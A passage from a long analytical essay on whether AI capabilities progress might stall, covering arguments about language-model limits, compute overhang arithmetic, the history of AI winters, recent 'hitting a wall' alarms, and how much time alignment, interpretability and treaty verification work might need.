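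The distinction matters to Byrnes's theory, but a pessimist only needs to know whether the combined system learns. Byrnes leaves that question open in the post, though elsewhere he says he expects it not to. RL is a precedent for such a combination. In the discussion under his 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he wrote that he had come to think RL was necessary for dangerous capabilities, and that the light RL of the time did not count. His diagnosis was good, but developers have since made RL a large part of training without giving up language models.

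In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to that post regretting the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs improve with every version and still won't take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that a world-changing system would need. His view is compatible with the rising scores that METR found at Anthropic. It also differs from a stall as defined earlier, because the most capable systems could improve every year without getting any closer to the dangerous level.

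Economic evidence may reveal such a gap better than tests do. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) borrows an argument from Byrnes against the idea that companies are simply slow to adopt new technology. Skilled immigrants find useful work almost immediately, so an AI system with the same abilities should too. If companies outside programming make little use of AI, the systems probably lack some of those abilities. AI revenue has grown very quickly since then, which weakens the argument, but adoption is still a sensible measure and gets more informative each year.

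### Ruthenis's predictions and the record so far

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, made more specific predictions in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He thinks language models solve problems whose solutions, or close variations of them, appear in their training data, and that people overestimate the models because they don't know what the data contain. In his view, a model can handle one task and fail at another that any person would find equally easy. Long projects are especially hard because the work gradually moves away from anything the model has memorised. He also thinks users overrate a model when they brainstorm with it, because they pick out the good ideas themselves and then credit the model.

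He predicted from this that larger models would bring only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". He expected RL to make models reliable in fixed settings but not to carry over to work that is hard to check. By the 2030s, he thought, language models would be useful tools but not autonomous engineers. In the comments he said he was about 80% confident, and he expected the evidence to settle the matter by the end of 2025.

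It did not settle the matter, and the results since then are mixed. Ruthenis thought METR's task lengths were too long because the tasks were unrealistically tidy, and he was right to distrust them. Naam found that OpenAI's models manage much shorter tasks in real work than their benchmark scores imply, which is close to what Ruthenis would have expected. Ruthenis also thought the rumours of programmers becoming ten times as productive were greatly exaggerated. Anthropic's employees gave METR even higher figures, but METR put little weight on them.

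His account of why models succeed has held up less well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that its designers meant to be unfamiliar, and people can solve all of them. *Current Limitations of LLMs* cited the puzzles as a continuing weakness because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored under 10%. That evidence was out of date by early September, when the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The best score in March had been 0.5%. Solutions in the training data can't easily explain this improvement unless OpenAI trained on a great many similar puzzles, which outsiders can't rule out. The difference between the two September scores also shows how much developers can gain by changing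 the software around a model.

Mathematics is the most awkward case for Ruthenis. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2025, but thought it might take years. He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. FrontierMath's hardest tier was added later, in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on that tier was about 5% at launch, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. FrontierMath covers only part of mathematics, and its answers are easy to check, but by his own standard, his other predictions now deserve less than 80% confidence.

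### How far argument can go without experiments

An argument about architecture can show that a precisely described system lacks some ability. For example, we can tell without an experiment that a network with fixed parameters and a limited context window cannot store years of new experience. But developers can change the system, so the argument doesn't rule out their finding a way around the problem. RL and the ARC-AGI-3 software were both changes of that kind.

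The sceptics' arguments are also incomplete, because Byrnes has never published a full case against language models. He explained in his 2023 post that some of his ideas, if correct, might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. Withholding them is consistent with his fears, but readers have to take an important step in the argument on trust or leave it out.

In a direct experiment, researchers could give a model several months of work in a field with no published record, allow any form of note-taking or retraining, and compare its improvement with that of a new human employee. They could then repeat this with each generation of models. If newer models scored higher on tests but improved on the job at the same rate, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now. Until somebody does this, very high confidence on either side seems unreasonable.

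The human brain learns continually and needs far less data than a language model, so some physical system can do what language models supposedly can't. The architecture arguments are therefore much better evidence for a stall or a long detour than for a permanent ceiling. Most of these sceptics expect the wait to be fairly short. Ruthenis guessed 5–15 years, and *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* forecasts AGI within a decade or two.

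### Byrnes's forecast of a sudden jump

Byrnes expects language models to stop short but still thinks AI will probably kill everyone. He finds it annoying when people treat the first belief as a reason to reject the second. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he wrote that 10 or 20 years would be more than enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale up new methods. He later guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at working things out in nearly every field, would probably arrive in 5–25 years.

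He expects the new method to resemble the brain's own way of learning. The human cortex repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times, and the genome that specifies it is small. Without any change to that design, people learned to farm, do physics and build rockets. He concludes that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. In his view, developers are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

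Byrnes derives several numbers from this, which he presents as guesses. One gaming graphics processor might be enough to train and run a system of human ability. Training would take a thousandth of the computing power that language models used in 2022, and perhaps two weeks. Once the method could do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take 0–30 person-years of research, compared with the millions that he says *AI 2027* assumes for the same progress. In calendar time, the method would go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman in at most two years, and possibly within a single training run.

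The change would be sudden because the two kinds of system acquire knowledge differently. A language model copies human text, so it becomes useful early but, in Byrnes's view, has trouble going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, much as AlphaZero taught itself board games from scratch. Language models would outperform it at everything for a long time, so few people would take an interest or invest. By the time it overtook them at anything important, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems, and it would pass human ability as easily as AlphaZero did.

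For a pessimist, a stall of this kind loses most of its advantages. It would provide extra years, but the danger would stay invisible until they were nearly over. Tests on leading language models would give no warning because the danger would come from a different kind of system. Regulators who watch large data centres would miss a project that needs one graphics processor, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known. A single group with a secret lead might slow the final stage by months but not by years. He concludes that researchers have to do the safety work while the method still looks like a toy, and they would have to hope that the work carries over to whatever replaces language models.

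He also thinks limiting the size of training runs could backfire. In the 2023 post he guessed that scaling and the search for better algorithms compete for effort, so a pause in scaling would lead more people to look for the new method. A stall would shift even more effort to that search, since developers would have no reason to keep enlarging models that had stopped improving.

The weak point in this argument is the step from a simple algorithm to a fast transition. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and decades of neuroscience have not explained the cortex, so the core algorithm could be simple and still very hard to find in working form. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of its games and could play millions in a day. But a system that has to learn how companies, laboratories or governments work can't speed up the world it is learning from, unless written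 records or simulations turn out to be good enough to learn from instead.

Byrnes reasonably replies that anyone who predicts a gradual transition should be able to name something that lets the new method do impressive work but then keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of anything. Slow feedback from the real world is one candidate, though it may not hold a system back for long if many copies can share what they learn. The figures of 30 and 30,000 person-years are both guesses, because there is no working brain-like system to study, but a pessimist can worry about the low figure without accepting it.

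### How soon a replacement might arrive

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion about timing without a theory of the brain. He asks how large an advance AGI would need if language models were not enough, then applies Lindy's Law, the *a*/(*a* + *t*) rule from his sigmoid essay, to the time since the last advance of that size. His list of landmarks dates the transformer to 2017, and nine years later the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. The list dates modern deep learning to 2010, so after 16 years, an advance that large has a 25% chance of arriving within a little over five years.

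He argues that needing a new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI) is no reason to expect AGI only in the distant future. He doesn't mention that the same formula also gives a substantial chance of a long wait, which is good news for a pessimist. The chance of waiting more than ten years is 9/19, or 47%, for an advance as large as the transformer and 16/26, or 62%, for one as large as deep learning. If language models stopped short tomorrow and one transformer-sized advance would restart progress, the formula would give nearly even odds of a stall of more than ten years. To reach the 15% used for *p* earlier, someone would need to put the chance of language models stopping short soon enough at about one in three.

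Applying the rule to Alexander's own list shows how wide a range of waits it allows. The entry before deep learning is the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, in 1967. Someone who applied the rule in 1976, nine years later, would have given a 25% chance of an equally large advance by 1979. The next entry, deep learning, came in 2010. The rule gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the result is consistent with it. The list also leaves out backpropagation, the standard method for training layered networks, which became widely known in 1986. Including it would split the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. There is no agreed measure of which advances are large enough to count.

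Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI now helps with the work. Byrnes disagrees about the help, and puts language models in the same category as programming tools and online paper archives, which make researchers faster but don't replace their thinking. METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which suggests that AI helps more than an ordinary tool does. But Anthropic was improving a kind of system it already understood, and finding a new kind may depend on abilities that language models lack.

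An advance as large as the transformer also might not be the one that AGI needs. If only half of such advances would be the right one, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 13%.

Alexander's boldest claim is that the interruption would last only a few months. He argues that developers have no reason to risk other methods while scaling still works, but that they have plenty of proposals waiting. If scaling failed, they would try these until one worked, and progress would resume.

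The change to reasoning models supports him. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, before GPT-4.5, its largest pre-trained model of that period, reportedly fell short of expectations, so there was hardly any gap between the old source of progress and the new one. But reasoning training added to language models rather than replacing them, and it worked almost immediately. Researchers have been trying for decades to make AI systems plan flexibly at several levels of detail, as people do, and a proposal that doesn't work yet would not end a stall in a few months.

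Testing the proposals could also take longer than he allows. An estimate for 2012–2023 put the total gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could trace less than a tenfold gain to innovations tested on small models, and less than another tenfold to other known innovations. Together these explain at most 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220. A summary by the same research group, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain to innovations that save more computing power in larger training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about a tenth as many processor-hours in its final training run as Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* finds that the model's most effective innovations also work best at scale.

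If the next method is like this, it will look unimpressive in small experiments, and a developer may need several large, expensive runs to find out which proposal is worth pursuing. That makes a gap of a year or two more believable than a few months, but it isn't nearly enough to suggest a gap of ten years.

### Whether the new method would arrive gradually

Many people who accept that language models need something more expect developers to add it to the existing models. The combined system would start at today's level and improve in steps, each of which would show up on the usual tests. A reader of Ruthenis's post pointed to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants reduced the training time 15-fold through 21 innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each. Another objection was that even the transformer changed the pace of progress in language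 modelling by less than a factor of two compared with the older networks it replaced. Ruthenis's forecast seems to require one innovation to cause a takeover within a year after eight quiet years, which would mean changing the pace by about a factor of eight.

This is a strong objection to his timetable. He thinks the missing idea may be a slight adjustment to existing language models. If so, it would probably resemble earlier adjustments, which brought steady gains.

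This objection is weaker against Byrnes, because he expects a method that doesn't build on language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he reviews three estimates that the efficiency of language-model training improves roughly three- to fourfold a year. Supporters of a gradual transition assume that a new method would go through a similar series of improvements. Byrnes argues that the series has been long because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, and that a brain-like method would not share this dependence. His claim can't be tested against the history of language models, which includes no system of the kind he has in mind.

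Even a method that combines well with language models could bring abrupt gains after a stall. In the past, innovations that work best at scale have brought gradual gains because computing power was growing at the same time. If developers already have the chips when the innovation appears, they can get most of the gain in one training run.

### Overhang

An overhang builds up when AI methods stop improving but chip-makers continue to produce better and cheaper chips. Developers either buy these chips to serve customers with existing models or leave them for others to buy. When somebody then finds a method that can use the extra computing power, its first large training run starts far above the scale at which the old method stopped. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. He thinks developers could scale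 up a method invented in 2030 without that delay, because the data centres would already exist.

Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years. A ten-year stall contains four doublings, so the same money buys 16 times as much computing power for the next method. The significance of that increase depends on how fast AI was improving before the stall. In the earlier example, effective computing power grew 15-fold a year, so a 16-fold increase equals about one year of progress.

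Let *T* be the number of years until dangerous AI without a stall, *S* the length of the stall, and *J* the years of progress that developers skip when it ends. Dangerous AI then arrives after

*S* + *T* − *J* years,

or as soon as the stall ends if *J* is larger than *T*. The stall therefore gains *S* − *J* years, and never less than *S* − *T*. With *T* at four years, cheaper chips alone have the following effect.

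| Length of stall | Computing power per dollar | Progress skipped | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3× | 0.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 years | 4× | 0.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | 16× | 1.0 years | 9.0 years |
| 20 years | 256× | 2.0 years | 18.0 years |

So an overhang from cheaper chips removes about a tenth of the delay, far less than people who worry about it often suggest. It would remove the whole delay if cheaper chips had been the only source of progress. Developers could then make up ten years of progress after a ten-year stall, and dangerous AI would arrive on its original date if that date was at least ten years away.

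The jump is much larger if the new method is also more efficient. Suppose a three-year stall ends because somebody finds a method that needs a thousandth of the computing power. Together with cheaper chips, this is a 2,300-fold gain, or 2.86 years of progress at the old pace, so less than two months of the delay remain. If the method would have appeared in the same year without a stall, the stall still delays dangerous AI by just over a year. Without it, developers would have had three years of ordinary progress as well as the new method, and dangerous AI would have arrived in year three instead of just after year four. Nearly all of the delay is lost only if the stall itself prompted the search for the new method, as Alexander and Byrnes both expect.

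A longer stall retains more of its value. If ten years pass, the stock of chips also grows tenfold beyond the gain from lower prices, and the new method is again a thousand times as efficient, the total gain is 160,000-fold, or 4.4 years of progress. Dangerous AI then arrives as soon as the stall ends. The pessimist still gains six years, but loses the four years of intermediate systems that researchers could have learned from without a stall. Anyone who thinks safety research needs practice on systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones might reasonably prefer those four years to the six gained.

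A stockpile of chips would also make it harder to prolong the stall deliberately. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites the importance of scale in past innovations as moderate evidence that governments could not hold back algorithmic progress without also limiting computing power.

The overhang shrinks or disappears if the stall causes a crash. Chip-makers improve their products because customers pay for the next generation. If AI investment collapsed, computing power per dollar might double every five years, and so quadruple in ten. If developers' budgets also fell to a tenth, the first training run using the new method would have 40% of the computing power of the last run before the stall. By then, most of the old chips would not be worth the electricity needed to run them. Progress would resume about four months behind where it had stopped, and rebuilding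 the chip factories could add years to that. On this view, a pessimist about AI should prefer a stall that ruins investors to one in which language models remain profitable and companies continue to fill data centres with chips.

All of this assumes that the next method needs a lot of computing power. One of Byrnes's critics estimated in 2025 that a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method would need no more computation than that, a crash in the chip industry would not prevent it. Ten years of ordinary price falls would cut the cost to $12,500.

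## Historical evidence: AI winters and false alarms

AI investment has crashed before. Histories of the field usually describe two "AI winters", one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987, in which sponsors withdrew their money and interest faded. People who expect a plateau often cite the winters as precedents, but their argument requires technical progress to slow, which doesn't always happen when funding falls.

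### Funding cuts in the 1970s

Early AI programs searched through possible sequences of steps until they found one that reached the goal. With ten options at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 candidates and a ten-step plan has ten billion, so programs that did well on toy problems ran out of time and memory on realistic ones. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that when researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity, they found this difficulty in nearly every problem they cared about. They had promised far more, with Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicting in 1960 that within 25 years machines would be capable of any job in an organisation.

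Most accounts name the Lighthill report as the trigger of the first AI winter. Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and in 1973 he concluded that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers promised. The government then stopped supporting AI research at most British universities. According to Haigh, the report was meant from the start to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory in Edinburgh, and it remains unclear whether it caused cuts anywhere else.

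American AI research depended on DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which had given a few laboratories large sums with few conditions. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the department to research with direct military use. DARPA also paid $3 million a year for a five-year project on understanding speech, then declined to fund a planned second phase after a dispute over how to test the results. The researcher Hans Moravec recalled hearing that DARPA meant to teach some people a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar contracts to almost nothing. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", although DARPA demanded more reports and more tangible results.

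Meanwhile the field grew. The main American association of AI researchers went from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, a rise of about 23% a year during what should have been the worst of the winter. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections, and a group at IBM worked on statistical speech recognition. Haigh concludes that the first winter never happened. Membership figures measure interest rather than results, so the field could have grown while research stalled. Still, it is hard to find a general halt in these years, and whatever winter there was ended in the early 1980s, when Japan set aside $850 million for a new generation of computers and Britain and the United States responded with large programmes.

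Neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, are a much better example of a technical stall. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. More layers would remove the limit, but researchers had no good way to train networks that had them until backpropagation became widely known in 1986. Neural networks made little progress for about 17 years and had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s, while other AI research continued.

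### The collapse of expert systems

The AI boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from interviews with specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM) describes the best-known one, XCON, which worked out how to assemble customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. XCON began with 480 rules. DEC claimed that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. Other companies rushed to buy expert-system software and Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language most AI researchers used.

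Expert systems couldn't learn, so people had to write and revise every rule. A small change in a company's products or practices could make a system useless. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and the software around them, and few other companies could afford that.

The Lisp machine market collapsed first, in 1987, when general-purpose workstations began to run the same programs for less money. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash in expert systems to their dependence on special hardware, while Haigh blames the shortage of people who could maintain them. If hardware had been the main problem, expert systems should have recovered once they ran on cheap desktop computers, but they survived only as a modest business. The National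 Research Council cites estimates from the late 1990s of 12,000 stand-alone systems in use and a North American market of $250 million a year. The limits of hand-written rules were probably the deeper cause.

Government funding also fell. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its effort to build a self-driving military vehicle and moved its computing budget towards faster numerical computers. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an online history with no named author, reports that DARPA's spending on expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988 and then fell to $3 million, a cut of 42%. These are small sums, and there seem to be no reliable figures for the field as a whole.

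DARPA did not give up on machine intelligence either. *Military Funding* describes DARPA's 1988 proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme on neural networks, which would have averaged more than nine times the peak budget for expert systems. The DARPA official in charge said, "The future of machine intelligence is not AI." The proposal doesn't show that DARPA spent the money, but it suggests that a sponsor who has lost faith in one method may look for another.

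The length of the second AI winter depends on how it is measured. The conventional dates are 1987 to 1993. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Mentions of AI in books were still falling in 2010, when they were at less than a third of their peak.

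### Progress without money

Many systems improved greatly during the second winter. In 1984 IBM could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. In 1997 Dragon Systems sold a program that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Judea Pearl worked out how programs could reason with probabilities, and Bell Labs put neural networks into commercial cheque-reading machines. Researchers often called such work pattern recognition or machine learning, partly because the name "artificial intelligence" had become an embarrassment.

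Judged by its ability to talk sensibly about any subject, AI improved little between 1971 and 2010. In 1971 the program SHRDLU could discuss a table of toy blocks in fluent English, and researchers hoped its techniques would extend to language in general, but they didn't. In the 1980s Doug Lenat set out to give a program common sense by writing down everyday knowledge, which he estimated would take 2,000 person-years. His project now has 30 million rules and has not produced the general intelligence he wanted.

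That is the longest stall in the record, and it was a stall in general ability, which worries pessimists more than good transcription does. But AI had never had much general ability, and a failure to get started is weak evidence about how often a field stalls after years of rapid improvement.

The end of the second winter is also a real case of overhang. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest and easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years. They trained it on graphics chips using backpropagation, a method that had been widely known for 26 years. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as in the earlier example, it had grown more than a thousandfold over those 26 years. In a 2009 summer project at Microsoft, Hinton and two students had already needed only months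 to match a speech system that had taken more than a decade of corporate work.

The collapse in AI funding had not prevented this, because people were buying computers and graphics chips for other reasons. Chip-makers today depend much more on AI companies.

This history supports part of Byrnes's prediction about the method that will replace language models, because a few groups outside the leading laboratories did develop the winning approach while most of the field ignored it. But they needed decades, and their systems were reading cheques long before they won the image contest. Byrnes could answer that a lack of computing power delayed neural networks and would not delay his brain-like method.

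### Grunewald's estimate

In March 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, put the chance of a new AI winter by 2030 at 5%. He defined a winter as a drop of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. Two winters in the 67 years since the field's founding would suggest a chance of a little under 20% by 2030, so he was assuming that this boom differed from the earlier ones. He didn't claim much precision, and said he would be relieved to be wrong, because people were unprepared for transformative AI.

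Grunewald was replying to William Eden, who had argued on Twitter that AI was too unreliable to be worth much, that computing power would soon stop growing fast enough, and that the products would not make money. Grunewald thought that the earlier winters had come mainly from a failure to produce impressive results, and that current systems were already producing them. He accepted that the newest abilities are always unreliable but argued that older ones quickly improve. In an earlier test, GPT-3 never correctly sorted a list of ten single-digit numbers in 50 attempts, while ChatGPT succeeded in all five of Grunewald's attempts. He also expected chips to keep improving, and products like ChatGPT to become profitable within one or two years. He thought even disappointment might not cause another winter, because investment in self-driving cars had held up after the cars failed to arrive on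 time.

Investment has since risen steeply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), the four companies planned to spend 77% more on buildings and equipment than in 2025, much of it for AI. His forecast of profits is harder to assess, because fast growth in AI revenue doesn't show that revenue exceeds costs.

Grunewald thought that if an AI winter came, one of the likelier causes would be that scaling stopped producing large improvements. He imagined a successor to GPT-4 that was trained with far more computing power but was not very impressive. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came close to that description, and investment kept rising. Apparently, disappointment with one method need not reduce investment when another is doing well.

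His 5% is an estimate of the chance of a funding winter, so it can't serve as *p*, the chance of a long stall in capabilities. Funding could fall without such a stall. If the four companies halved their planned spending for 2026 and other investors did the same, that would count as a winter by his standard, yet the four companies would still be spending almost nine-tenths of what they spent in 2025. Research could continue on that budget, though probably more slowly. A technical stall might also go on for a year or two before investors noticed.

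### Walls announced since 2022

Marcus made the best-known announcement of a limit in his March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Tests of even larger models showed that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, a program built on hand-written rules had beaten the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus inferred that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that further progress would require combining neural networks with older, rule-based AI.

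The observations were sound, but some of the disappointment arose because developers had been training oversized models on too little text. Later that month, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that their Chinchilla model outperformed one four times its size. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much better than GPT-3 at the kind of reasoning Marcus had tested.

Four years earlier, Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning* that the method might be "approaching a wall", citing his own warning from 2012. He later told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is compatible with GPT-4 and years of further improvement, so it doesn't imply a plateau.

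The next alarm came from inside the industry in November 2024, when Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet before co-founding OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Leaks to the press described the same trend at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That December, Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarised an essay in which Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl pointed out that no large developer had made a convincing leap since GPT-4.

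Some sceptics took this as proof that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall, though Sutskever himself said, "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argued that only pre-training had slowed and that gains were continuing from later stages of training and from reasoning models such as o1.

In February 2025, GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm the leaks, because OpenAI's much smaller reasoning models easily beat it at competition mathematics. GPT-5's cool reception that August restarted the same argument.

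| Alarm | What people observed | What sceptics inferred | Wait for clear gains | Source of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's essay, March 2022 | Large models still poor at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense | Scaling is near its limits | 12 months at most, until GPT-4 | Larger pre-training runs with more text |
| Reports on pre-training, November 2024 | Disappointing runs at three developers | Deep learning has hit a wall | None, since o1 was already available | Reinforcement learning and longer answers |
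| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | The largest model lost to smaller ones at mathematics | More pre-training is no longer worthwhile | About two months, until OpenAI's o3 | Reinforcement learning and longer answers |

The waits are short partly because developers always have something nearly ready to release. They are also measured by whatever improved most, which since late 2024 has been mathematics and programming. Narayanan and his co-authors expected longer answers to help much less with work such as translation, because a model that doesn't know a language's idioms cannot work them out by reasoning. Their essay also described a gap between what models can sometimes do and what they do reliably enough to be left unsupervised. Marcus made much the same complaint in 2022, and that part of his essay remains accurate.

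### Whether pre-training really slowed

Sutskever's statement and the leaks could be accurate even though AI as a whole kept improving. Outsiders don't have the figures that would settle this, and the people who do have commercial interests. Narayanan and his co-authors advised readers to give less weight to insiders for this reason. They mostly had optimists in mind, but the advice also applies to Sutskever, who had recently left OpenAI to start a company that could not hope to outspend it.

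The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is consistent with scaling laws still holding. If each full generation takes a hundred times as much computing power as the last, the half-step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would have taken about ten times as much, and the formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts 11% lower loss for every tenfold increase. A model that matched this formula exactly would still have disappointed people who were hoping for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

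Larger training runs had become much more expensive. The largest run of 2020 cost about $4 million, so one ten times as large would have cost an extra $36 million at the prices of the time. By 2025 the largest run cost about $1.2 billion, and a tenfold increase would have cost nearly $11 billion more. Reinforcement learning was still cheap, so any sensible company would have moved its effort there.

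So the slowing was probably real when measured by improvement per dollar, which is what matters to a developer. The evidence for a technical ceiling on pre-training is much weaker. None of the reports established that larger runs had stopped lowering the loss, and a method can look finished merely because a newer one gives more improvement for the same money.

A more cost-effective method arrived before progress stalled, which matters to pessimists who hope a stall will give them more time to prevent a catastrophe. No such method arrived in time for neural networks after 1969, or again in the 1990s, when researchers lacked the computing power and data to show what the networks could do. Reinforcement learning is now expensive too, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether another cheap method is ready to replace it. Developers found timely replacements in 2022 and 2024, which is some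 evidence that they are good at finding them, but two cases can't show that they always will.

### The base rate of stalls

The simplest way to use this history is to count the winters. There were two in the 70 years from the field's founding in 1956 to 2026, or about 3% a year. If dangerous systems are four years away, as in the earlier example, that rate gives an 11% chance that another winter begins before they arrive. Leaving out the 1970s winter, which Haigh rejects, lowers the chance to 6%. Counting both winters, the end of American funding for machine translation in 1966 and the abandonment of neural networks in 1969 raises it to 20%.

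The worked example needs a stall of at least ten years. Only the second winter lasted that long across most of the field, and only by the longer estimate of its length, so the relevant figure is 6%. Because that figure is based on a single event, its standard 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 27% over the four years. The second winter was also mainly a loss of money, and many of the best systems improved during it, so on a strict count AI as a whole may never have stalled for ten years.

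It is also unclear whether past AI winters are comparable to a future stall. According to Haigh, early AI was vulnerable to changes in its sponsors' enthusiasm because a handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and had almost nothing to sell. The first two conditions hold again today, but AI companies now have many paying customers. They also depend on resources that have to multiply every year, which researchers in 1974 and 1987 did not. A stall caused by running out of money, chips or text after a long period of exponential growth would be new, so its probability can't be estimated by counting past winters. The historical evidence alone supports a *p* closer to 5% than to 15%. Justifying the higher figure would require arguments about resource limits or architecture.

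The false alarms since 2022 are a reason to be sceptical of the next alarm, but they hardly lower the chance of a stall. Suppose a stall begins in 3% of years, and critics announce that progress has hit a wall in 90% of those years and in half of all other years, roughly their recent rate. An announcement then raises the chance that a stall has begun from 3% to only about 5%. A year without an announcement would be more informative, lowering the chance to 0.6%.

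At least one warning of an AI winter proved right. In 1984, when funding was growing quickly and conferences were starting to feel like trade shows, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case to the main American AI meeting. Within five years, the military's autonomous vehicles and the Japanese project would fail, start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He called this unlikely, but most of it happened. The decline he described was in funding and reputation, and researchers kept working under the new names.

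## Research-time estimates: how long a stall would need to last

Past stalls in AI lasted from a few years to a few decades, and the projects that pessimists want to finish during the next one vary about as much in length. Some would take perhaps five years and require working models to experiment on. Others require a treaty, and one requires children not yet born to grow up and become researchers. How long a stall would need to last depends on which of these projects is necessary, which nobody knows.

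### Alignment, interpretability and verification

Alignment theory is the hardest of these jobs to put a date on, because researchers can hardly say how far they are from a solution when they don't know what it will look like. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, addresses the question in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that human alignment researchers are so scarce and slow that a hard version of the problem would take them a very large amount of time, but he doesn't give a number.

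Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a clearer target because researchers can test their tools on existing models. Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years. His company does a lot of this research and he was arguing for more of it, so the estimate may be optimistic. It also assumes researchers keep studying roughly the kind of model they study now.

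An international agreement to limit AI would need inspectors who can tell whether a country is cheating. Carlsmith thinks computing power is the best thing to watch, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had paused, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, and he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-ending system.

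He doesn't estimate how long such a system would take to set up. Diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of his precedents, and it entered into force four years after it opened for signature in 1993. Under an AI treaty, a country might also have to show inspectors how its next model works to prove that it is safe, and the inspectors could pass the details to its rivals. Chemical inspections raise this problem to a lesser degree.

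### Human intelligence enhancement

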